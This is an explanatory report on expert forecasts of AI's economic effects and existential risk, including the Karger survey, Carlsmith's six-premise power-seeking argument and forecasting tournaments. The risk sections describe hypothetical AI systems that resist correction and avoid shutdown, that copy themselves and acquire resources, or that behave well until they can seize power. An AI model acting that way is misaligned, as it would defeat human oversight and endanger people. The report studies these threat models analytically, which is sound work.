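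The match between the weighted average and the overall median is partly luck. The weighting rule applies to means, but respondents were asked for medians. The researchers then took the median across respondents, so the forecasts for slow and rapid progress may come from different people. The same calculation for participation in 2050 gives 57.6%, while the economists' overall median was 58.3%. This gap doesn't mean that any economist contradicted themselves. Karger and colleagues checked each person's answers separately. If someone's overall forecast lay outside the range of their three scenario forecasts and they didn't correct it, the researchers removed that overall forecast.

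### What the median hides

The overall forecast hardly reflects the uncertainty about the effects of rapid progress, because it gives rapid progress so little weight. For some outcomes, including growth and participation, respondents also gave low and high values for both the overall and rapid forecasts, with a 10% chance of a result below the low value and a 10% chance of one above the high value. Under rapid progress, the economists' median low and high values for growth in the late 2040s were 1.0% and 7.0%. Over five years, the economy would grow by about 5% at the low rate and 40% at the high rate.

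Under rapid progress, the forecasters' range for labor force participation in 2050 was 45.5% to 61%. The top of that range is close to today's rate, while the bottom would mean tens of millions fewer people working or looking for work. A pension system that could cope with 55% participation might fail at 45%, so a government would need to know the low end as well as the median.

Respondents also disagreed about the most likely outcome. About a quarter of the economists expected growth of at least 5% a year to 2030 under rapid progress. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% for the rest. Perhaps few people in either group consider the overall median of 55% the most likely result. The first group has only about 15 people, so its exact median is unreliable, but some economists do expect AI to bring both high growth and a large fall in participation.

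### Two ways to combine ranges

Karger and colleagues combined people's ranges in two ways. For their main results, they took separate medians of everyone's low, central and high values. They also fitted a probability curve to each person's three values and averaged the curves. This pooled distribution keeps the disagreement between people.

One forecaster might expect 2% growth, with a range of 1% to 3%, while another expects 8%, with a range of 7% to 9%. Taking the midpoint of each pair of values gives a forecast of 5%, with a range of 4% to 6%, which neither forecaster considers likely. If each forecast is a bell-shaped curve, the pooled distribution has peaks at 2% and 8% and a range of about 1.3% to 8.7%.

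The two methods differ less than this in the survey, but the difference matters at the extremes. The economists' high value for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress is 7.0% as a median and 8.4% in the pooled distribution. The pooled distribution also implies about a 14% chance that the participation rate falls below 45% in 2050.

The researchers prefer the medians to the pooled distributions as a forecast because earlier studies suggest that medians may be more accurate. Pooling can make the range too wide even when every individual's range is right. The researchers use the pooled distributions to study disagreement, including whether it is mainly about AI progress or about its effects. The pooled distributions also show which outcomes at least some experts take seriously.

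Medians can also hide extreme answers. One economist put the low value for growth in 2050 at −100% because they saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. The median would have been the same if that economist had answered −1%.

### Anchoring on past data

People's estimates often stay too close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The survey showed charts of past growth and other outcomes next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on the charts. Anchoring could explain why overall growth forecasts to 2030 were within about 0.1 points of the recent average in every group, and why most life satisfaction forecasts stayed near the current 6.72.

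But past growth is also a sensible starting point for a forecast, and the economists gave reasons for expecting AI to have a gradual effect. The survey can't separate the two explanations because it has no comparison group that answered without the charts.

Moderate anchoring would make little difference to the overall forecast. If anchoring to the charts halved the boost that economists expected from rapid progress, they would have forecast 4.2% growth in that scenario without the charts, instead of 3.3%. The weighted average would still be only about 2.6%. Anchoring would matter more for the rapid-progress forecasts, which a government would use to prepare for that case.

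### Whether the rapid scenario goes far enough

Some people in the AI industry expect faster and more extreme change than the rapid scenario describes. In the survey, AI experts forecast 8% unemployment in 2050 under rapid progress, and economists forecast 6%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

Karger and colleagues accept that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme expectations. The "rapid" scenario covers everything faster than moderate progress, from AI that just meets its description to systems far beyond it, so a forecast for the whole category will be lower than one for its most extreme part. The scenario also stops short of the full automation that Korinek and Suh assume for their 18% figure. But to reach that figure, economists who forecast 3.5% would have to change their views on adoption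 or bottlenecks as well as on AI.

The data on industry staff make it hard to tell how common the extreme expectations are. The researchers picked research and engineering staff at random within companies, so the group should be more typical of the industry than chief executives are. But only 27 took part, most of those invited did not reply, and the published medians combine their answers with those of policy researchers.

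The first growth forecast runs from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, so it ends almost a year before AI has to meet the scenario's description. If growth stayed at 2.4% for the first three years, it would have to average about 4.7% over the last two for the five-year average to be 3.3%. The economists' forecast for rapid progress may therefore allow for a faster acceleration than the five-year average suggests.

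The scenarios don't specify what happens to AI after 2030, which is a problem for the 2050 forecasts. One economist wrote that AI would probably reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in all three scenarios, only at different times. If a forecaster assumes this, the difference between their slow and rapid forecasts for 2050 reflects only the effect of getting such AI earlier. That effect could be small even if the AI itself changes the economy enormously.

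## Do forecasters disagree more about AI's progress or about its effects?

If one forecaster expects economic growth of 2.5% a year and another expects 18%, they may disagree about how good AI will get or about how very good AI would affect the economy. After collecting the published estimates, Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues). By "the economics" he meant AI's current impact, how fast it is adopted, and how well its services can replace people's.

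The estimates he collected assume very different AI capabilities. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. It assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale, and it left out outdoor and physical jobs. Korinek and Suh's estimate of 18% assumes AI that can do every task.

Karger and colleagues checked the claim against their survey and concluded the opposite, that economists disagree more about AI's effects than about its progress. Economists who gave rapid progress similar chances still disagreed about how fast firms would adopt AI and whether new jobs would make up for lost ones. Respondents who gave rapid progress an above-median chance had only slightly higher overall growth forecasts than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. The researchers' main evidence is a calculation of how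 much of the spread in the forecasts comes from each source.

### Dividing up the spread

Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The law of total variance divides it into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Here Y is the outcome and S is the scenario that occurs. The term E[Var(Y | S)] is the within-scenario variance, the average spread that would remain if we knew the scenario. The term Var(E[Y | S]) is the between-scenario variance, which comes from not knowing the scenario. With two scenarios, it equals p(1 − p)d², where p is the chance of one of them and d is the gap between their expected outcomes.

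In the earlier example, an economy has a 20% chance of growing by 10% and an 80% chance of growing by 2%. The between-scenario variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 8², or 10.24. If growth within each scenario has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the within-scenario variance is 1, and uncertainty about which scenario will occur accounts for 91% of the total variance. If the standard deviation is five points, the within-scenario variance is 25, and that share falls to 29%.

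Karger and colleagues split each part again into individual forecasters' uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. For the between-scenario part, let pᵢ be the probability that forecaster i gives to rapid progress. Individual uncertainty about the scenario is d² times the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and disagreement about it is d² times the variance of pᵢ across forecasters.

The calculation uses the probability curves fitted to each person's forecasts. The researchers had these curves only for the overall forecast and for rapid progress, so they treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario and worked out its mean and variance from the other answers. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029, this gave:

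| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Economists' disagreement about growth within a scenario contributes 16.1% of the variance, roughly 50 times the 0.3% contributed by their disagreement about which scenario will occur. Only these two figures measure disagreement, and the researchers base their reply to Cunningham on them.

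Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. The typical economist is very unsure about growth even when told how AI will develop. In the pooled forecasts, the standard deviation of growth is 1.49 percentage points. Learning that progress would not be rapid would lower it only to 1.36, and learning that progress would be rapid would raise it to 1.98.

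### Why the scenarios account for so little

The small between-scenario share can be reproduced from the published forecasts. Economists' median growth forecast is 3.3% under rapid progress. Their forecasts for slow and moderate progress, weighted by probability, average 2.33%, so the gap is 0.97 points. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, the share is:

0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97² / 1.49² ≈ 0.051

This closely matches the published 5.1%, even though this calculation uses medians and Karger and colleagues used the means of fitted curves. The 4.9% and 0.3% in the table add up to slightly more than 5.1% because of rounding.

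Because the formula squares the gap, a larger effect of rapid progress would quickly change the result. Suppose economists all raised their forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario so that the average was 18%, but didn't change their minds about how likely that scenario is. If the within-scenario variance stayed at about 2.1, the gap would be 15.67 points and the between-scenario variance about 29.6, or 93% of the total.

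The between-scenario share still includes individual uncertainty, so it doesn't measure disagreement alone. The last column below therefore compares forecasters' disagreement about AI's progress with their disagreement about its effects. Its figures are approximate because they depend on the rounded 0.3%, which implies that economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

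| Average growth forecast under rapid progress | Share of variance from not knowing the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario, relative to disagreement about growth within it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (survey) | 5% | 0.02 times |
| 6.5% | 50% | 0.3 times |
| 10% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| 18% | 93% | 5 times |

Forecasters disagree more about the scenario than about growth within it only when the average forecast for rapid progress reaches about 9% or 10%. Karger and colleagues give an invented example of this. One forecaster sees a 40% chance of rapid progress and expects 8% growth if it happens, while another sees a 10% chance and expects 6%. Disagreement about the scenario accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within it accounts for 3%.

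Cunningham's claim would therefore be right for a group who agreed that rapid progress would bring 18% growth but disagreed about its probability as much as these economists do. It would be wrong if they were divided about that effect. For example, if half the economists raised their forecasts by 14.7 points, enough to take 3.3% to 18%, and the other half didn't, disagreement about growth within a scenario would be about 16 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen.

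The two claims conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different groups of forecasts. Cunningham's list includes models of full automation, while most economists in the survey expected modest growth even under rapid progress. The small between-scenario share is partly a result of those modest forecasts, so we can't conclude from it that AI progress will matter little to the economy. But the modest forecasts are evidence against Cunningham's claim, because many advocates of explosive growth would expect far more growth from the AI in the rapid scenario.

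For some pairs of forecasters, it is unclear which disagreement matters more. Suppose an enthusiast gives rapid progress a 90% chance and expects 18% growth if it happens, while a sceptic gives it a 14% chance and expects 3.3% growth. If both expect 2.33% growth otherwise, their overall forecasts are 16.4% and 2.5%. Accepting only the enthusiast's probability would raise the sceptic's forecast to 3.2%, and accepting only the enthusiast's growth figure would raise it to 4.5%, so most of the gap remains unless the sceptic accepts both.

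### How far to trust the split

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have imagined different AI under the same scenario, because each scenario combines research, software, robots and other abilities. If one economist pictured rapid progress with excellent robots and another pictured it with clumsy ones, the calculation would count their disagreement about AI as disagreement about its effects. The researchers think this had little influence. Most people who departed from the scenarios in their written explanations assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, though they could still have disagreed about how far robots would lag.

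The categories are also coarse, since the rapid scenario has no upper limit. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this could make forecasters appear to disagree more about effects than they do.

Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario hides the widest disagreement about AI. A quarter of economists gave slow progress a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. For rapid progress, the corresponding figures were 6.7% and 20%. These quartiles suggest a standard deviation of about 30 points in the chances of slow progress. Economists expected growth to be 0.6 points higher under moderate progress than under slow, so this disagreement would account for roughly:

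0.3² × 0.6² / 1.49² ≈ 0.015

That is 1.5% of the variance, several times the published 0.3% but still far below 16.1%.

The researchers also discarded answers they couldn't reconcile. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects about 6% growth under it, but sees only a 10% chance that growth will exceed 3% across all scenarios. No forecast for slow and moderate progress can make these answers consistent. In the calculation, such a person's implied variance for those two scenarios can come out negative, which is impossible. Between 11% and 21% of economists' fitted forecasts failed this way, depending on the question and year. Some failures may come from the fitted curves rather than people's beliefs. People who give rapid progress a high probability and a large effect are more likely to fail this test, so discarding their answers may have made the scenarios look less important.

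For growth, the researchers also capped the pooled forecasts at 10%, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. Some experts had forecast growth well above this cap. It makes sense for describing the typical economist, but it removes much of the difference between ordinary growth and the explosive growth on Cunningham's list.

Most of these problems probably make disagreement about AI progress look smaller than it is. But the ratio for economists' growth forecasts to 2030 is about 50 to 1, so the problems would have to be very large to reverse that result. The size of the ratio is much less certain than which disagreement is larger.

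### Jobs and other groups

The other groups' forecasts divide in a similar way. Each row of the table adds up to about 100%.

| Group and forecast | Individual uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Individual uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth 2045–2049 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists, participation 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
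| Economists, participation 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| AI experts, growth 2025–2029 | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| AI experts, participation 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters, growth 2025–2029 | 83.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, participation 2050 | 71.8% | 25.4% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| General public, growth 2025–2029 | 75.5% | 17.5% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

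For growth and participation, uncertainty about the scenario accounts for at most about 7% of the variance in any group. The share is smaller for some other outcomes. It is 0.1% for economists' forecasts of median household income in 2030.

People disagree most about labor force participation in 2050. The standard deviation of the economists' pooled forecasts rises from 4.0 points in 2030 to 6.7 in 2050, and the share of the variance that comes from disagreement within scenarios grows from 11.6% to 39.7%. Among AI experts, this disagreement is larger than their individual uncertainty. Many of these experts therefore seem fairly confident about AI's long-run effect on work but disagree about what that effect will be.

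The 2050 figures are weaker evidence against Cunningham than the 2030 ones because the scenarios stop at 2030. If people disagree about AI progress after that date, the calculation counts this as disagreement about AI's effects, which could explain part of the 39.7%. To separate the two, a survey would also have to specify AI's abilities in 2050.

### Whether one model could reconcile the forecasts

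Verschuere and Cameron give a different explanation in a 2026 working paper, which they summarise in ProMarket. They think forecasts vary so much because economists estimate growth, jobs and prices in separate models, and because those models focus on what AI can do now rather than how fast it spreads and how much of each job it can eventually take over.

They start from the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete end to end, since the tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up the job. By their estimate, AI can eventually automate about 12% of construction, 68% of information, technology and finance, and 75% of customer service. They then model how fast AI becomes able to do tasks, and how fast firms buy it, reorganise around it and replace workers with it. They expect reorganisation to determine productivity and replacement to determine job losses.

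In their model, AI adds about $1.5 trillion to US output within five years and $2 trillion in the long run, while eliminating around 20 million jobs and lowering prices by 7% to 8%. US output is now about $30 trillion a year, so the five-year gain amounts to roughly one percentage point of extra growth a year. That is well above Acemoglu's estimate but far below those from models of full automation.

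Using one model prevents some contradictions, because a forecaster who predicts large savings on labour has to account for the lost wages and for who gets the benefit. But a consistent set of forecasts can still be wrong, and Verschuere and Cameron don't measure how much of the spread between forecasts comes from using separate models. Some of the spread they describe comes from comparing different quantities. They contrast Acemoglu's productivity gain of under 1% with Goldman Sachs's $7 trillion, about 7% of world output.

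Their emphasis on adoption fits the reasons economists gave in the survey for expecting modest growth. However, they assume that the share of each job AI can automate won't rise as AI improves, because the remaining work is physical, regulated or based on relationships. In assuming this, they take a side in the dispute about AI progress. Someone who expects robots to do most building work would reject the 12% limit for construction, whatever they thought about adoption.

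The evidence that AI has already had large effects is also uncertain. Verschuere and Cameron report that the sectors most exposed to AI are 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022, and that exposure explains about 70% of the differences in productivity gains between sectors, but technology and finance could have pulled ahead for other reasons. They also find 2.9 million fewer jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would imply. But the pandemic began well before ChatGPT's release, so some of the shortfall may have nothing to do with AI. Both authors work for the trading firm Liminal Capital and disclose that they could benefit if AI-related assets rise in value.

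In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) also use a single model but vary the path of AI's abilities between 2026 and 2030. They estimate output, wages and unemployment under modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. A model like this can show how much AI progress would matter if its description of the economy is right, but not how many economists accept that description.

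## How do forecasts of catastrophe depend on the trajectory?

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Their risk estimates depend on how likely it is that AI capable of this will arrive by a given date, and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. Growth forecasts also depend on the probability of each scenario and what would happen in it, but the economy grows in every scenario, so doubling the probability that economists gave to rapid progress barely changed their average growth forecast. If only advanced AI can cause the catastrophe, the other scenarios add nothing to the risk, and doubling the chance of such AI doubles the risk.

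### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that people will permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He worries that an AI system with the wrong goals might work against the people trying to correct it, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with money, computing power and nobody able to switch the system off.

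The argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

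| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
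| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would qualify, and humans surviving without any power could too.

Carlsmith has the most doubt about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he thinks it would be very hard to build an AI system that never seeks power in unintended ways, but that developers may only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He also expects tests to reveal many faults before release. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still very far from the end of human control. Governments and companies would have strong reasons to act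 after a disaster of that size.

The first premise is about timing, and the others are about danger. Setting the first to certainty and leaving the rest alone gives:

1 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.079

So even if APS systems were certain to become feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's figures would put the risk at 7.9% instead of 5.1%. Disagreement about the danger premises can change the estimate much more. Someone who kept his 65% for timing but gave the third and fifth premises 80% each would arrive at 21%.

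This calculation assumes the danger is the same whenever the systems arrive. But Carlsmith's probabilities for the later premises cover every arrival date up to 2070, and a system built in 2030 would have 40 years to cause a catastrophe by then, while one built in 2068 would have two. A reader who is certain that APS systems will arrive by 2030 should therefore reconsider those probabilities too.

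In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note doesn't break down the new total, but being certain about the timing would have raised his earlier estimate to at most 7.9%, so he had probably become more worried about the danger as well. He had warned that his numbers were unstable. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

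A single percentage doesn't show how much of an estimate reflects ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six. CSET recommends reporting both the probability that the evidence supports and the highest probability that it allows.

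### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier premises came true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks human extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI, objects that people do this badly. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and got about 2%. But winning the first four stages would have shown that Trump was a stronger candidate than expected, so his chance at the fifth should have been well above 50%. People find it hard to adjust their estimates that far for hypothetical wins.

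Forecasters may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, in which case just adding steps can lower the forecast. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, but six at 80% give 26%. An outcome can also happen without some of the steps. For example, scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive.

Carlsmith accepts the point about other routes, so he calls his product a lower bound and would add one or two percentage points for them. On the rest, he replies that some outcomes do need many things to go a certain way, and a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly can overlook this. He also tried the argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones but still attractive (35%), and they cause the catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to his first answer. This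 is only weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because he was already used to the six-premise version.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspects that even this is too low, partly because of the same bias. But he and Carlsmith both multiplied three numbers, so the number of steps can't explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%.

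Timing also explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for the first premise, which concerns timing, and kept his own figures for the others, his result would rise from 4.6% to 6.0%. If he kept his own timing and adopted Soares's two figures for the danger, it would rise to 59%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the views of a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, and revised them. The institute paid for persuasive explanations. It couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, so for long-range questions it rewarded participants for accurately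 predicting each other's forecasts.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI specialists) |

The tournament counted a fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction. Several teams argued that AI would struggle to kill that many people even if it tried, because some people live in deserts, on small islands and in remote forests, and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction. Their low extinction estimate does not measure the chance of Carlsmith's outcome, because AI could take power from people without killing them all.

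According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds over months of discussion, even among the most active and despite being able to earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, because no one would be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

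The format may also be to blame. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described anonymous team-mates, hastily written notes and replies that took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The experts weren't typical of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions that had settled by mid-2025. Their similar accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's view of 2100.

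People are also bad at putting numbers on very unlikely events. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the institute gave everyday examples and asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it gave examples of rare events and asked for odds. The institute didn't run this comparison on the experts or superforecasters. They should be less easily swayed, but nobody knows how much less, and even a tenfold difference would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

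### Sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject, AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned experts, found through Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

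The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, a much narrower outcome than Carlsmith's. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

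The researchers asked for "cruxes", questions about the near future whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown on its own. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take such a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if evaluators found no such system. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

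That figure averages over both possible answers, so an unexpected answer could have a larger effect. As an example of a good crux, the researchers describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%. An event with a 20% chance would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.4% if it occurred and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. The higher estimate is more than triple the original, which is a big change, but it is still far below 20%.

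The two groups also differed on what evidence would change their forecasts. The most useful questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment, while those for the sceptics were about new lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities were of little use for either group. Faster economic growth or better test results might therefore lead people to expect advanced AI sooner without changing how dangerous they expect it to be.

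Some of the disagreement came from assumptions the two groups held before they discussed AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Learning the answer to a question that resolves by 2030 would help little in choosing between these starting points. The study was also small, and the researchers picked people who disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from its 5% figure how far near-term evidence would move AI researchers in general.

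### More recent estimates

Risk estimates are often collected years before they are published. The tournament paper came out in 2025, but its forecasts closed in 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the journal version of the adversarial collaboration, and the survey of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2025 both use answers from 2023. In that survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

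The economists' survey of 2025 and 2026 is newer, but it didn't ask about extinction, and the economist who saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe was only one of 69. The older medians may well be out of date. New ones could be higher or lower, since AI has advanced quickly but people also pay far more attention to its risks.

### How much depends on when the AI arrives

Several of these estimates can be split the same way as Carlsmith's. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. For the other estimates in this table, the last column is the overall risk divided by the forecaster's probability that the AI arrives.

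| Forecaster | Outcome | Overall risk | Risk if the AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Permanent loss of power by 2070 | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Soares | Permanent loss of power by 2070 | 77% | 90% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 1% |
| Tournament AI specialists | Extinction by 2100 | 2% | 6% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.13% |
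| Concerned experts, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 20% | 23% |

The tournament's overall figures are slightly lower than before because they cover only the people who answered the follow-up, including just over 20 AI specialists. The specialists' overall risk estimate is about nine times the superforecasters', and this falls to six times when both groups assume that AGI arrives. That assumption raises both groups' estimates, more than quadrupling the superforecasters', but removes only a small part of the disagreement between them.

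In the 2023 collaboration, expectations about AI progress by 2100 explain none of the disagreement about catastrophe between the sceptics and the concerned group. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group.

But the two sides disagreed about the trajectory after that point. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI will replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, or thought AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm.

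Over a longer period, the groups were much closer. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The question counted extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Because it changed both the period and the outcomes, the answers don't show how much of the agreement comes from the extra time. The tournament's follow-up changed only the period. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the AI specialists put it at 6% and 7%. The gap between the groups therefore fell from sixfold to a little over twofold.

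### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

Faster progress makes a catastrophe before a given date more likely, even if it doesn't make AI more dangerous. Suppose that once APS systems exist, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% a year. If they arrive in 2030, the risk by 2070 is 7.7%. If they arrive in 2060, it is 2.0%, because the same yearly risk starts 30 years later.

Less time to prepare would raise the yearly risk itself. Carlsmith expects weak AI systems to cause small accidents before powerful systems cause large ones. After an accident, companies can recall products, researchers can study what went wrong, and governments can pass laws, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. If AI takes ten years to go from weak to powerful, people have time to respond to several accidents this way, but if it takes six months, the next generation may be in use before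 anyone has understood the last failure.

He gives two other reasons to worry about speed. Rapid change would disrupt society more generally, which could leave governments less able to respond. It would also give a bigger advantage to whichever company or misaligned AI system was ahead. Extra preparation would help with the disruption but wouldn't necessarily remove that advantage, so speed could be dangerous in itself.

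Most of the argument, however, is about how fast AI improves compared with how fast people get better at controlling it. If AI sped up safety research as much as the development of new systems, a short transition might allow as much technical preparation as a long one. Elections, court cases and treaty negotiations would be harder to speed up. Slow progress alone wouldn't guarantee safety. Carlsmith notes that failures could keep getting worse for years if safer systems cost more and careful developers lose out to careless ones. A misaligned system might also behave well until it has a realistic chance of taking power, leaving people with no earlier accidents to learn from.

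Visible progress can also lead people to prepare. Six of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates during the 2023 collaboration, which began soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk.

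## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

A government preparing for advanced AI can ask forecasters how likely each trajectory is, as Karger and colleagues did. It can also test its plans against several trajectories without deciding which is most likely. The OECD and the UK government have both published AI scenarios for this purpose, and neither gives them probabilities.

### The OECD's four trajectories

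In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) present four scenarios, written for the OECD, of what the best AI systems could do in 2030. They reviewed research published up to October 2025, extended past trends and interviewed nine specialists in AI and robotics. A larger group of experts then commented on the scenarios.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it needs from people |
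|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Detailed instructions, background information and checking |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Clear tasks, guidance and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that might take people a month | General direction and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive tasks as well as people or better | Collaboration where necessary, as AI pursues broad goals and revises them itself |

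Hobbs and colleagues also scored nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. If progress accelerates, AI scores 4 on the two robotic abilities and 5 on the rest. Variants of the scenarios cover uneven progress. In one, "Forgetful AI", AI is capable but poor at learning and remembering.

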